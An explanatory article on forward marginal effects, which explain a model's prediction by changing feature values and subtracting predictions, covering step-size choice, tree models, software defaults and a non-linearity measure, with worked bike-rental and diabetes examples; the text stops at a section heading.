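# Forward differences as local explanations: changing observed feature values to explain a prediction

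## What a forward difference is and how to compute one

A forward difference is a way of explaining one prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model. To compute one, the analyst changes one or more of the facts recorded about a case, runs the model again, and subtracts the original prediction from the new one. For example, if a model predicts a rent of 900 euros for a flat, and 960 euros after the analyst adds ten square metres to the recorded floor area, the forward difference for that change is 60 euros.

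Features are the recorded facts about a case, such as floor area, age, blood pressure or the weather. A trained model is a rule that turns a list of feature values into a number. This rule is called the prediction function, written f. The observed point, written x, is the case being explained, with its feature values exactly as recorded. The calculation only requires the model to return a number for any feature values the analyst enters, so the model can be a black box, such as a random forest or a neural network, whose inner workings are too complex for anyone to read. The research literature usually calls a forward difference a forward marginal effect, or FME.

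### Effect and importance

*Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024), which set out the method in its current form, distinguishes a feature's effect from its importance. A forward difference is an effect. It measures how much a given change in the feature raises or lowers the prediction. Importance is a looser notion of how much the feature matters to the model, and researchers measure it in several ways. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles a feature's values across the data set and records how the model's performance changes. The resulting score has no direction, so a hospital could learn that age ranks first among the features of its risk model and still not know whether ten more years would raise or lower a particular patient's predicted risk, or by how much.

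In a linear regression without interaction terms, adding one unit to a feature changes the prediction by that feature's coefficient, for every case. The coefficients of a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, are on the scale of log odds, so they don't directly give the change in the predicted probability. Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, fitted a logistic regression to data on 10,335 people from a US health survey to predict diabetes. The coefficient for age was 0.059, and Williams remarks that such a number has little intuitive appeal for most people.

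The predicted probabilities from the same model are easier to read. For someone with average values on race and sex, going from age 20 to age 30 raises the predicted probability of diabetes from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. Going from 60 to 70 raises it from 6.4 to 11.0 percent. The coefficient and the ten-year difference are the same in both cases, but the second increase is about nine times as large as the first. If a model this simple has no single "effect of age", a random forest is unlikely to have one, so it makes sense to ask about one case and one change at a time.

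### The definition for numerical features

Let S stand for the features the analyst moves and -S for all the others. The observed point then splits into two parts, x_S and x_-S. The step, h_S, is a list of amounts, one for each moved feature. The forward difference is

FME = f(x_S + h_S, x_-S) − f(x)

The first term is the prediction at the changed point and the second is the prediction at the observed point. To compute the forward difference, the analyst runs the model on the observed case, adds the steps to the moved features in a copy of the case, runs the model on that copy, and subtracts the first prediction from the second. The result is in the units of the prediction, such as euros, rentals or percentage points of risk. For a classification model, f is the score or probability of one class, which the analyst picks beforehand.

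In numerical analysis, a forward difference goes from x to x + h, a backward difference from x − h to x, and a central difference from x − h to x + h, skipping x itself. Only the forward difference starts from the case as it is and measures what happens when it changes, whether the step h is positive or negative. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023), the paper introducing an R package for the method, includes an example with a negative step, in which humidity falls by 10 percentage points.

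A forward difference is a single number, however many features change. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Marginal Effects*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, gives a clinical example. Raising a patient's systolic blood pressure by 10 mmHg adds 3 percentage points to the predicted risk of a heart attack. Raising it by 10 mmHg and LDL cholesterol by 15 mg/dL together adds 4.1 points. The same formula gives both results, but the second uses a step for each feature, h = (10, 15).

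### Categories, and the older habit of a common reference

A category such as "misty" has no amount to add to it. Here the analyst chooses a category c and puts it in place of the observed one:

FME = f(c, x_-j) − f(x)

where j is the feature in question and x_-j stands for all the other features, left as they were. The chosen category plays the part that the step plays for a number. If the case already belongs to category c, both terms are the same and the difference is zero. The package's own explainer, *Why FMEs?*, leaves such cases out of the definition altogether, which makes no difference to a single explanation, though it does once somebody starts averaging.

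Econometricians and sociologists usually handle categories differently. Williams describes how to compute the effect of race on diabetes. The first step is to compute the probability of diabetes for the first person in the data as if that person were white, whatever their actual race, with everything else unchanged. The second is to compute it again as if the same person were Black. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect for that person. In Stata, the statistics program Williams was writing for, the output calls this difference "the discrete change from the base level". With k categories, each person has k − 1 such effects, all measured from the same base.

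The conventional effect starts from a reference category that the analyst fixes for all cases, while the forward difference starts from the category observed for each case. The table shows both for a change to rain, in a model with three kinds of weather and "clear" as the conventional reference. All other features keep the values recorded for that day.

| Observed weather | Forward difference to rain | Conventional effect of rain |
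|---|---|---|
| Clear | f(rain) − f(clear) | f(rain) − f(clear) |
| Misty | f(rain) − f(misty) | f(rain) − f(clear) |
| Rain | 0 | f(rain) − f(clear) |

The two numbers agree on a clear day. On a misty day, the conventional number compares two kinds of weather that the day did not have. That is fine if the aim is to compare two hypothetical populations with everything else matched, such as one all white and one all Black, which is how Williams explains the procedure. But it is an odd way to explain the prediction for a single misty day. Scholbeck and colleagues sometimes call the chosen category c the "reference category", which can be confusing because c is where the change ends in their definition, while in older usage the reference is where it begins.

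Numbers and categories can move together. If feature j is numerical and feature l is a category, the step becomes a pair (h_j, c_l), and

FME = f(x_j + h_j, c_l, x_-S) − f(x)

An analyst could, for instance, make a day five degrees warmer and rainy at the same time. Scholbeck and colleagues offer this as a unified definition because the second term is always the prediction for the case as observed.

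### One day of bike rentals

Löwe and colleagues use a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., as the example throughout their paper. The data cover 731 days and include the number of bikes rented each day and nine features: season, year, holiday or not, day of the week, working day or not, weather (clear, misty or rain), temperature, humidity and wind speed. On the first day in the file, the temperature was 8.2 °C, the humidity was 81 percent, the weather was misty, and people rented 985 bikes.

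Löwe and colleagues trained a random forest on these data to predict the daily count. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts days into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, and its prediction is the average over the trees. Nobody could find the effect of temperature by reading through so many trees. The researchers set aside 48 days for which a temperature 5 °C higher would have fallen outside the range of the data. For each remaining day, they raised the temperature by 5 °C, left the other eight features unchanged, and computed the forward difference.

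The largest difference belonged to a day with a recorded temperature of 8 °C:

f(13 °C, everything else as on that day) − f(8 °C, everything else as on that day) = 2,699 rentals

Löwe and colleagues report only the difference between the two predictions, so the reader cannot tell whether 2,699 rentals doubles the forecast for that day or adds a smaller fraction. They picked that day because it had the largest effect, nearly nine times the average over the days they kept. The number is still complete as an explanation of that one prediction. Raising the temperature by five degrees and changing nothing else raises this forest's prediction for that day by 2,699 rentals. It does not follow that a warmer day in Washington would really have led to that many more rentals, because the subtraction uses only the model's predictions.

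Even a much smaller step gives quite different results from day to day. The introductory guide to the fmeffects package trains its own forest on the same data and raises the temperature by 1 °C. The differences for the first three days in the file are 147, 235 and 61 rentals.

### Two runs of the model, two points on a curve

Computing a forward difference takes two runs of the model. If the analyst has kept the first prediction, each further forward difference for the same case takes only one more, so trying all the other categories of a feature with k categories takes k − 1 extra runs. The analyst doesn't need to fit a second model or draw samples. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, repeating the calculation with the same case and the same step gives the same answer. By contrast, LIME, a popular method for explaining predictions, can give a different explanation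 on each run.

A forward difference is exact only for the fitted model used to compute it. Training a random forest involves chance, so two forests grown from the same data will differ a little. In the forest of Löwe and colleagues, switching dry days to rain lowers predicted rentals by 803 on average. In the forest from the package guide, the same switch on the same days lowers them by 736. Each figure is exact for its own forest, but the gap of 67 suggests that the third digit is not a reliable guide to how rain affects cycling.

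A plot that many analysts already use contains the same information. An individual conditional expectation curve, here called an individual curve, shows the prediction for a single case as one feature runs over its range and the others stay fixed. If v is the value typed in for the moved feature, the curve is

ICE(v) = f(v, x_-S)

At v = x_S the curve passes through the prediction for the observed point, and at v = x_S + h_S it passes through the prediction for the changed point. Hence

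FME = ICE(x_S + h_S) − ICE(x_S)

The forward difference is the vertical gap between two points on the curve. This is also true when several features change, but two features give a surface instead of a curve, and more than two give a shape that can't be drawn.

A plot of hundreds of individual curves gives a rough idea of how predictions change with temperature, but, as Löwe and colleagues point out, it is hard to find one particular day in the plot and measure how a five-degree change affects its prediction. A forward difference gives that number without the plot, but leaves out the rest of the curve, including what the prediction does between the two points.

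### Which parts of the model cancel

Since the model runs twice on nearly the same input, much of what goes into the first prediction also goes into the second and drops out. To see exactly what drops out, write the prediction function as a sum of two parts:

f(x) = A(x_S, x_-S) + B(x_-S)

B collects every term that involves only unmoved features. A collects the rest, meaning every term with at least one moved feature in it, alone or in combination with others. Moving x_S changes A and leaves B where it was, so

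FME = [A(x_S + h_S, x_-S) + B(x_-S)] − [A(x_S, x_-S) + B(x_-S)] = A(x_S + h_S, x_-S) − A(x_S, x_-S)

and B is gone. Scholbeck and colleagues call this additive recovery. Their own proof for several moved features writes out only the terms made up entirely of moved features and leaves out those that mix moved with unmoved ones. The result holds with the mixed terms included, as the split into A and B shows.

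When a model contains interactions, the forward difference for one feature can depend on the values of others. If f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, increasing x₁ by h gives a difference of a·h, which does not depend on x₂. With an added interaction, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁·x₂, and the difference becomes a·h + c·h·x₂. The term b·x₂ still cancels, but c·h·x₂ remains because the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₂.

Scholbeck and colleagues show this in two simulations. In one function, x₂ is added to x₁ over the range in question, so raising x₁ by 2 changes the output by 2 whatever the value of x₂. In the other, the two features are multiplied, so the same change in x₁ changes the output by 2·x₂, which is positive for some cases and negative for others. The explanation should therefore include the recorded values of the features that were not changed. On another 8 °C day with a different season or humidity,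 the 2,699 could easily be different.

### A difference is not a rate

A five-degree increase raises the prediction by 2,699 rentals, an average of about 540 per degree. If the model is linear, this average is also the effect of a one-degree increase. For other models, according to the slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, halving the step does not halve the effect and can even increase it. One of the test functions of Scholbeck and colleagues is f(x) = 5·sin(2x) for positive x. Starting from x = 1, a step of 2 lowers the output by 5.9, while a step of 1 lowers it by 8.3, because the curve falls and then partly rises again before x = 3.

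Dividing also doesn't work for some of the changes that the definition allows. There is no numeric distance between "misty" and "rain" to divide by. When temperature rises by 5 °C and humidity falls by 10 percentage points, the two amounts are in different units, and there is no obvious single number to divide by. Leaving the difference undivided lets one definition cover numbers, categories and mixtures of the two. However, a forward difference can't be interpreted without its step, so the effect has to be reported as, for example, "2,699 for 5 °C more".

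The rate does have a well-known limiting case, the derivative effect, which is the slope of the prediction function at the observed point.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in several fields arrived at this subtraction more or less separately, and they disagreed about whether to divide the result by the step size. One of these fields is sensitivity analysis, which studies how the output of a model, often an engineering or environmental simulation, depends on its inputs. In 1991 Morris proposed the elementary effect, a forward difference for one input divided by the step size. The Morris method moves through the input space one input at a time, running the model after each change, to find out with little computation which inputs matter at all. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity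 analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have redeveloped some of its tools without giving credit. The forward difference is arguably one of those tools.

The other line of work comes from applied statistics, where researchers wanted to report logistic regression results in terms readers could follow. They called a forward difference that is not divided by the step a discrete change. Long (2016) defines it as the additive change in a probability when one variable changes and the others stay at specific values. Löwe and colleagues trace the Stata software for such calculations to a 2005 implementation by Bartus. The margins command, which Williams explains, was introduced in Stata 11 and made these calculations routine. Williams still listed effects for individual cases as a desired feature and computed them by hand. For the effect of race on diabetes, they ranged from 0.6 to 10.8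 percentage points, with an average of around 4. In 2019 Mize and colleagues, including Long, built a framework for testing whether discrete changes differ between two models. Earlier, in 2007, Gelman and Pardoe had proposed their "predictive effect", a forward difference for one feature divided by the step.

By 2024, "marginal effect" could mean a slope, a difference between two predictions, or a switch from a reference category, and econometricians used the slope by default. That year, Scholbeck and colleagues chose the difference between the predictions at the changed and observed points, without dividing by the size of the change. They used this definition for every type of feature and for any number of features changed at once, and recommended it particularly for black-box models. The calculation was already old, and other R packages, including marginaleffects, could do it under different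 names.

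## Choosing how far to move a feature

An analyst can compute a forward difference with a step of 5 °C, 1 °C or a thousandth of a degree. Each step gives a different exact number, so the analyst has to choose a step for reasons other than exactness. The analyst could seemingly avoid this choice by shrinking the step until only the slope of the prediction function remains, since the slope doesn't depend on a step size.

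### The slope at the observed point

For one numerical feature j, the derivative effect is

slope at x = limit of [f(x_j + h, x_-j) − f(x)] / h as h goes to 0

The derivative is a rate, such as rentals per degree. Readers usually turn the rate back into an effect, as in "one more degree adds 60 rentals", which reintroduces a step of one degree. The sentence also assumes that the prediction function continues in a straight line from the observed point. Scholbeck and colleagues base much of their case for forward differences on the argument that interpreting a derivative requires a step size, even though computing it does not.

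Take f(x) = x². The slope at x is 2x, so the slope predicts that a step h will change the output by 2xh. The true change is

(x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h²

and the error is h². Starting from x = 3, a step of 0.1 adds 0.61, very close to the 0.6 that the slope predicts. A step of 1 adds 7 instead of 6, and a step of 10 adds 160 instead of 60. At x = 0 the slope is zero and predicts no change for any step, although a step of 2 adds 4.

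Logistic regression predictions curve more gently. In Williams's diabetes model, the slope for age is the coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For the 60-year-old with a predicted probability of 6.4 percent, the slope is 0.059 × 0.064 × 0.936, or 0.35 percentage points per year. Adding one year raises the prediction by about 0.36 points, so the slope is close enough for a change that small. Extrapolating the slope over ten years gives an increase of 3.5 points, but the model's prediction rises by 4.6.

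According to the online book for marginaleffects, a package for R and Python, reading a slope as the effect of one more unit is an approximation for small changes near the point. It may be a bad approximation if the function is non-linear or the feature has a small scale. In the bike data, for example, humidity is a proportion, so one more unit would raise humidity on the first day in the file from 81 to 181 percent.

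### What a longer step smooths out

If the prediction function is differentiable, the fundamental theorem of calculus connects a forward difference to the slopes along the way:

f(x_j + h, x_-j) − f(x) = ∫₀ʰ f′(x_j + u) du

Here f′ is the slope with respect to the moved feature. Dividing both sides by h gives the average slope between the observed value and the changed one. When several features move, the change in the prediction is the sum of each feature's step times its average slope along the straight line between the two points. The identity still holds when f has isolated sharp corners, as many neural networks do.

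For x², the average slope over a step from x to x + h is 2x + h, which is the slope at the midpoint of the step. A forward difference therefore describes the interval between the observed value and the changed one. A smoothed slope centred on the observed value requires a central difference.

Averaging matters most when a model has fine wiggles. Suppose a model has learned a straight line with a tiny ripple on it:

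f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

On a plot, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) looks like a straight line because its ripple is only 0.01 high. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11 depending on the case's value of x. A step of 1 gives a difference between 0.98 and 1.02 for every case. In general, a ripple of height a and frequency ω can change the slope by as much as aω, but it can change the difference per unit over a step of length h by no more than 2a/h. The second bound doesn't depend on frequency, so a long step limits the effect of even a very fast ripple.

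Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) proved a related result for image classifiers in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They studied methods that randomly disturb an image many times and average the network's slopes, or the squares of the slopes, over the disturbed copies. Taking slopes amplifies fast variation in the model's output, while averaging over the disturbed copies damps it. Together, the two operations let through a band of frequencies that depends on the size of the disturbance.

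A forward difference averages over an interval instead of over random noise, but the trade-off is much the same. The same authors also showed that one of these methods, a squared version of SmoothGrad, can give contradictory explanations when only the size of the disturbance changes. They warn that people are tempted to look for the setting that produces the explanation they expected. Anyone trying out different step sizes for a forward difference faces the same temptation.

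A smoother answer isn't always more accurate, because the ripple it removes is part of the fitted model. An engineer debugging the model may want to see that ripple. If predicted risk rises sharply within a narrow range of doses, a step ten times as wide as that range spreads the rise over the whole step, and the reader can't tell where it happened.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree predicts the same number for every case that ends up in the same group. As one feature increases, the prediction stays flat except for jumps at splits. The slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that most observations lie on flat parts, so most derivative effects are zero.

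Suppose a small tree predicts 2,000 rentals below 10 °C, 3,500 from 10 to 15 °C, and 4,500 above that. On an 8 °C day:

- one degree more changes nothing
- five degrees more adds 1,500 rentals
- eight degrees more adds 2,500

For a tree, a forward difference is the sum of the jumps between the observed value and the changed one. The average-slope identity fails because the average slope over the interval is zero while the difference is not. A zero for the one-degree step is still correct, since this tree makes the same prediction at 8 °C and 9 °C, but it doesn't show that temperature has no effect on the tree's predictions.

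Short steps also make similar cases look different. On a 9.5 °C day, one more degree crosses the first split and adds 1,500 to the prediction, but on the 8 °C day it adds nothing. A step of five degrees adds 1,500 on both days.

Scholbeck and colleagues give an example of a tree that has learned a U-shaped relationship. At x = −2.5 the slope is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a split and lowers the prediction, as expected on the falling side of a U. They suggest using the spread of the differences across a data set to judge how many cases crossed a split. Counting the differences that are zero is simpler and more direct.

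The trees in a random forest split at different values, so the forest's jumps are smaller and closer together. In a forest of 500 trees, each split contributes a five-hundredth of the jump in its own tree. The curve can look almost smooth, but its slope is still zero nearly everywhere.

Software that estimates slopes numerically, by dividing the change in prediction by a tiny step, can produce results more misleading than zeros. If the step is 0.004 °C, a day at 9.999 °C crosses the split in the small tree above and gets a slope of 1,500 / 0.004, or 375,000 rentals per degree. If the other 730 days in a file of 731 all get zero, the average is 513 rentals per degree, all of it from one day that happened to lie just below a split.

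### When a slope is the better tool

For a linear model, the slope times the step equals the forward difference, so the choice between slope and forward difference doesn't matter. For other smooth models, the slope is the right measure when the real change is tiny. If a thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the slope times 0.1 is a good estimate of how far that error could shift the prediction.

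Some questions are about rates. Economists often want an elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome for each 1% change in a feature. The function described in marginaleffects' *Slopes (aka Partial derivatives, Marginal Effects, or Trends)* can return elasticities as well as plain slopes. Scholbeck and colleagues note that the derivative is the natural definition of an input's local importance in sensitivity analysis. Some global measures in that field average derivatives over many sampled points.

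The amount of computation can also determine whether to use slopes or forward differences. In a differentiable neural network, a single backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once. Forward differences need one extra run per input, so an image with a million pixels needs at least a million extra runs.

Convention can also be a reason to report slopes. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (Feltham, 2026) presents a new Julia package that uses derivatives for continuous features and discrete changes for binary and categorical ones. The package is built for linear models, generalized linear models such as logistic regression, and mixed models, all of which have smooth prediction functions. A researcher who wants results comparable with an existing literature on such models will probably have to report slopes. This reason doesn't apply to random forests, which have no useful slopes to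 report.

### One curve, five answers

The size of the step can change the sign of the effect as well as its size. Scholbeck and colleagues' test curve, f(x) = 5·sin(2x), has a slope of −4.16 at x = 1. For several steps from x = 1, the table gives the change predicted by this slope, the actual forward difference, and the average slope along the step.

| Step h | Slope × step | Forward difference | Difference ÷ step |
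|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −4.25 |
| 0.5 | −2.08 | −3.84 | −7.68 |
| 2 | −8.32 | −5.94 | −2.97 |
| 3 | −12.48 | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| π | −13.07 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from x = 1, a step of 2 lowers the prediction considerably, a step of 3 raises it slightly, and a step of π leaves it unchanged. All three results are correct. The curve falls until x is about 2.36, climbs to a peak at about 3.93, and then falls again. The difference is therefore negative for steps up to about 2.71 and positive for larger steps until π. A step of π spans one full cycle of the curve, so the smoothing removes the entire signal along with any noise.

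The simulated feature ranges from −5 to 5, and every step in the table ends well inside that range, so extrapolation beyond the data is not the cause. A non-linearity measure can show that the curve bends within a step, but it doesn't determine which step to report.

Few real features behave like a sine wave, but many have a best value in the middle of their range. On a cool day, five more degrees might bring pleasant cycling weather, while twenty-five more might bring a heatwave. A good model of bike rentals could well predict more rentals after the first change and fewer after the second.

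Even without a reversal, real effects can be far from proportional to the size of the step. *Plot Comparisons*, part of the documentation for Bambi, a Python package for Bayesian regression, includes a model of how many fish groups of visitors catch at a state park. For a group with no children that uses live bait and has brought a camper, going from one person to two adds 2.9 fish to the expected catch, while going from one to four adds 26.4, about nine times as many for a step three times as long.

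### Ways to choose the step

*Counterfactual comparisons*, in the book for the marginaleffects package, divides a comparison of two predictions into three decisions: which feature to change, how to change it, and how to compare the results. Its formulas include an increase of one unit, an increase of one standard deviation, and a change from the feature's minimum to its maximum. All are legitimate, and a fitted model gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

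Sometimes the question specifies the step. Suppose a bike-rental company asks how its forecast of tomorrow's rentals would change if the day were 5 °C warmer than expected. The step is then 5 °C, and the forward difference is the change the company asked about. Because the step comes from outside the analysis, nobody can tune it to get a nicer result. But many explanations start with a vaguer request, such as "why is this patient's risk so high?", which doesn't specify a step. A step that comes from the question may also be so large that it takes the case beyond the data the model learned from.

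Without such a question, many people use a natural unit. For body weight, Scholbeck and colleagues consider one kilogram a natural increment, but not one gram. If there is no obvious unit, they consider the unit in the data file a reasonable default. Two analysts with the same file will then choose the same step, and most readers will know how to interpret the result, because people also read linear regression coefficients as the change in the prediction for one more unit. But units are often arbitrary. One degree Fahrenheit is a little over half a degree Celsius, so an American and a European analyst who both "add one degree" get different differences from equivalent models. A unit can also be too small or too large. Adding one dollar to annual income will leave almost any prediction unchanged, and adding one to humidity recorded as a fraction gives an impossible value.

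A 1 kg change in body weight may be a natural step but too small to matter. Scholbeck and colleagues suspect that 1 kg has few physiological consequences while 5 kg might have noticeable ones, and a doctor could advise a patient to lose 5 kg if the model predicts a good result. Choosing an amount the patient can act on makes the explanation more useful to them, but this only works for features that someone can change, so it doesn't work for age. An amount that is realistic for one patient may also be unrealistic for another, and if each patient gets a different step, the differences between their explanations reflect the steps as well as the model.

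Steps based on the spread of the data make it easier to compare features with different units. Such a step is the same change in temperature whether the data are recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The usual choice is one standard deviation. Löwe and colleagues also list percentages of the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the values) and the mean or median absolute deviation.

However, a step based on the feature's spread makes the explanation depend on who else is in the data. The same patient, with the same model, gets a different number if the analyst computes the standard deviation from a hospital's own patients instead of a national survey. A few extreme incomes can make the standard deviation larger than most people's salaries. The interquartile range resists extreme values, but if more than three quarters of the cases have the value zero, as might happen with the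 number of previous heart attacks, the range is zero and so is the step. "One standard deviation more" also means little to a patient, so the analyst should convert it back into kilograms or years.

The last option is to compute the forward difference for many step sizes and look at all the results. Scholbeck and colleagues did this for a model that predicts how tasters rate Portuguese white wines. They took one wine with 10.7 percent alcohol, from a data set ranging from 8.0 to 14.2 percent, and computed the forward difference for a series of changes in alcohol. This wine's predicted rating changed strongly, although the average effect over all the wines was close to zero. They also changed alcohol and pH together, trying combinations of steps that were multiples of 20 percent of each feature's interquartile range.

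A scan shows whether a finding still holds with a somewhat longer or shorter step, and it would reveal the sine curve immediately. But for one feature, a full scan is the individual curve minus the observed prediction, so it no longer gives the single number that made forward differences attractive. For three features with ten step sizes each, a scan takes a thousand runs, and no plot can show the result. It also gives the analyst many answers to choose from. Löwe and colleagues allow exploratory scans but recommend some reasoning about step sizes beforehand.

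A sensible procedure is to base the step on the question or on a realistic change where possible, and to record it before running the model. The analyst can then check the result by computing the forward difference for a few nearby step sizes, and report those results if the sign changes. Steps based on a feature's spread are worth their drawbacks mainly for comparing features. An analyst who wants an average over many cases can also use the differences between recorded cases as steps.

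### How the step changes the ranking of features

People often line up the effects of several features to see which matters most. Löwe and colleagues report these average differences for their forest of bike rentals:

| Change to each day | Average change in predicted rentals |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 °C higher | +58 |
| Wind 1 mph faster | −25 |
| Humidity 1 percentage point higher | −20 |
| Humidity 10 percentage points lower | +108 |
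| Temperature 5 °C higher | +307 |

With the smallest steps, temperature ranks first, then wind, then humidity. If humidity moves by 10 points while the others still move by one unit, humidity ranks first. If temperature then moves by 5 °C, it ranks first again.

Multiplying the small steps up is no substitute for running the longer ones. Five times 58 is 290, not far from 307, but ten times 20 is 200, and the ten-point drop in humidity gave only 108. (The humidity steps also go in opposite directions, and the averages for the longer steps cover slightly fewer days.)

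Categories make the comparison more lopsided. The package's summary for the same forest lists numerical and categorical features together. Switching days to winter lowers predicted rentals by 942 on average, a much larger change than the 58 for a one-degree temperature step. But the switch is a complete change of season, while one degree is a normal difference between one day and the next. The switch can't be made smaller, so only a longer temperature step would make the comparison fairer.

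The choice of step size can change the ranking of features even when the model is linear. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk per year of age and 0.2 points per mmHg of blood pressure. With one-unit steps, age has the larger effect. In a study where age has a standard deviation of 5 years and blood pressure has one of 20 mmHg, steps of one standard deviation give 2.5 points for age and 4 for blood pressure. In another study where age has a standard deviation of 15 years, the same model gives 7.5 points for age, so age again has the larger effect.

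A common step works well if the features share a scale. Scholbeck and colleagues simulated data in which ten features all run from 0 to 1, and trained a support vector machine, a black-box model, on them. One feature had a coefficient of 10 in the formula that generated the data and another had a coefficient of 5, so a step of 0.1 should change the output by 1 and 0.5 respectively. The average forward differences were 0.92 and 0.46, slightly low but still in a ratio of two to one. With most real data sets, analysts must decide what counts as an equal step before they can rank the features, and a published ranking should include the step used for each one.

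### Steps that are too small to compute

A tiny step can fail in a tree model because it crosses no split. In a smooth model, it can fail because of rounding. Many neural networks return numbers with about seven significant digits, and near 985, neighbouring numbers in that format are roughly 0.00006 apart.

Suppose the true slope on some day is 50 rentals per degree. A step of 0.01 °C should change the prediction by 0.5, and rounding hardly matters. A step of 0.000001 °C should change it by 0.00005, which is less than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. The computed difference will typically be 0 or 0.000061, and dividing by the step gives a slope of 0 or about 61.

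Two errors pull in opposite directions here. A long step picks up curvature, and a short one magnifies rounding. If each prediction is off by at most δ because of rounding, the error in the estimated slope is at most roughly

|f″|·h/2 + 2δ/h

where f″ measures how quickly the slope itself changes. The first term shrinks with the step and the second grows. The sum is smallest at h = 2·√(δ/|f″|), so beyond a certain point a smaller step makes the estimate worse. A central difference gets rid of most of the first term. For x², a step from x − h/2 to x + h/2 gives exactly 2x after dividing by h, whatever the size of h.

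Rounding error is mainly a problem when you divide the forward difference by the step to estimate a slope. Without that division, the error stays at around 0.00006 rentals, which is harmless. A tiny step still makes the difference useless, because the difference is then close to zero for nearly every smooth model.

Some black boxes round their outputs coarsely. If a hospital's software displays risk only in whole percentages, adding one year of age may not change the displayed risk, even though the unrounded prediction has gone up. For a feature such as the number of rooms in a flat, the smallest sensible step is one room, because a step of 0.001 would describe a flat that can't exist.

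### What the software does by default

Many analysts use their software's default step instead of choosing one. Packages differ in both the size of that step and where it starts.

| Function | Change to a numerical feature if the analyst sets none | Where the change starts |
|---|---|---|
| fmeffects, fme() | No default: the analyst must enter a step | Observed value |
| fmeffects, ame() | +1, or +0.01 if the feature has a small range | Observed value |
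| marginaleffects, comparisons() | +1 | Observed value |
| marginaleffects, slopes() | 0.0001 × the feature's range, then division by the step | At or just beside the observed value |
| Bambi, comparisons() | One unit, half of it on each side | The feature's average |
| Margins.jl | Derivative | Observed values or a chosen profile |

In fmeffects, the function for individual differences has no default step, so the analyst has to choose one, while the function for averages supplies a default for every feature. *Model-Agnostic Interpretations with Forward Marginal Effects*, Löwe and Scholbeck's manual for version 0.1.4 of the package, also documents two checks that are off by default: the non-linearity measure and the test for steps that leave the range of the data. According to the manual, each call accepts either numerical steps or category switches, but not both, so a single call can't make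 a day both warmer and rainy, even though the theory allows it.

In marginaleffects, a single number gives a forward difference from the observed value. According to the package's *Comparisons Between Predictions Made With Different Regressor Values*, the named options "sd", "iqr" and "minmax" instead compare fixed endpoints taken from the data. For "sd", the endpoints are one standard deviation apart, centered on the feature's mean.

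Suppose temperature has a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. For an 8 °C day, "sd" compares 11 °C with 19 °C, neither of which is the day's temperature. An analyst who wants a forward difference of one standard deviation should calculate the standard deviation first and enter it as a number, which compares 8 °C with 16 °C. A global setting can also turn every numerical step into a centred or backward one, so two people running the same line of code may get different results.

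The manual gives two formulas for slopes. One goes forward a full step from the observed value, and the other goes half a step to each side. The default step is a ten-thousandth of the feature's range, and at that size the two formulas will usually agree closely for a smooth model. For a feature that spans 40 °C, the step is 0.004 °C, which produced the slope of 375,000 rentals per degree in the small tree above. The default suits the regression models that the package is mostly used for, but it is a poor fit for random forests. According to the manual, some models need a different step to avoid numerical problems.

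Bambi centres its one-unit difference on the feature's average. If the analyst asks for a separate result for every case, the other features keep their recorded values, but this feature still moves between the same two values for everyone. The result is not a forward difference, because it ignores the case's own value of the feature, though it is a reasonable way to describe a model as a whole. Bambi prints a message whenever it fills in a value that the analyst left out, so the choice is at least visible.

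## Checking whether the effect builds up evenly along the step

A forward difference uses only the predictions at the two ends of a step. Scholbeck and colleagues give the example of a patient whose predicted risk of diabetes rises by 5 percentage points when the analyst adds ten years to their age. Adding five years wouldn't necessarily raise the risk by 2.5 points, because the whole rise might come in the first year, or the risk might dip for five years and then climb steeply.

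Sometimes the effect builds up almost evenly along the step. In Williams's logistic regression, going from 60 to 70 adds 4.6 points, and going from 60 to 65 adds 2.0, close to the 2.3 that would be half of the ten-year effect. In the small tree that predicts 2,000 rentals below 10 °C and 3,500 from 10 to 15 °C, the effect is far from even. On a 9.5 °C day, adding half a degree raises the prediction by 1,500 rentals, as much as adding five degrees.

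The non-linearity measure (NLM) scores how evenly the effect builds up. It equals 1 if the prediction moves in a straight line from one end of the step to the other. It falls as the prediction departs from that line, and it has no lower limit.

### From two predictions to a score

The calculation starts with the straight path from the observed point to the changed point. Let t be the fraction of the step completed, from 0 to 1. The prediction along the path is

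P(t) = f(x_S + t·h_S, x_-S)

At t = 0.5, every moved feature has gone half of its own step. If the effect built up evenly, the prediction would follow the line that joins the two end predictions:

L(t) = f(x) + t·FME

The first integral adds up the squared gaps between the actual predictions and this line:

(I) = ∫₀¹ [P(t) − L(t)]² dt

On its own, (I) is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the output. A gap of 50 is small for a model of daily bike rentals and enormous for a model of risk in percent. Scholbeck and colleagues considered other ways to compare two curves, such as the Hausdorff and Fréchet distances from geometry, and rejected them for the same reason. They divide (I) by a second integral, which measures how much the prediction varies along the path at all. If M is the mean prediction along the path, then

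M = ∫₀¹ P(t) dt

(II) = ∫₀¹ [P(t) − M]² dt

NLM = 1 − (I)/(II)

This is the formula for R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits, applied to a continuous path instead of data points. An ordinary regression uses the best-fitting line, so its R² can't be negative on the data used to fit it. The NLM can be negative because its line has to pass through the two end predictions and may fit worse than a flat line at the mean.

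The published formula also multiplies both integrals by the length of the step, √(h₁² + … + h_s²). For a joint step in temperature and humidity, that length mixes degrees with percentage points. This doesn't affect the ratio, because the length is the same all along the path and cancels.

### Working it out for x²

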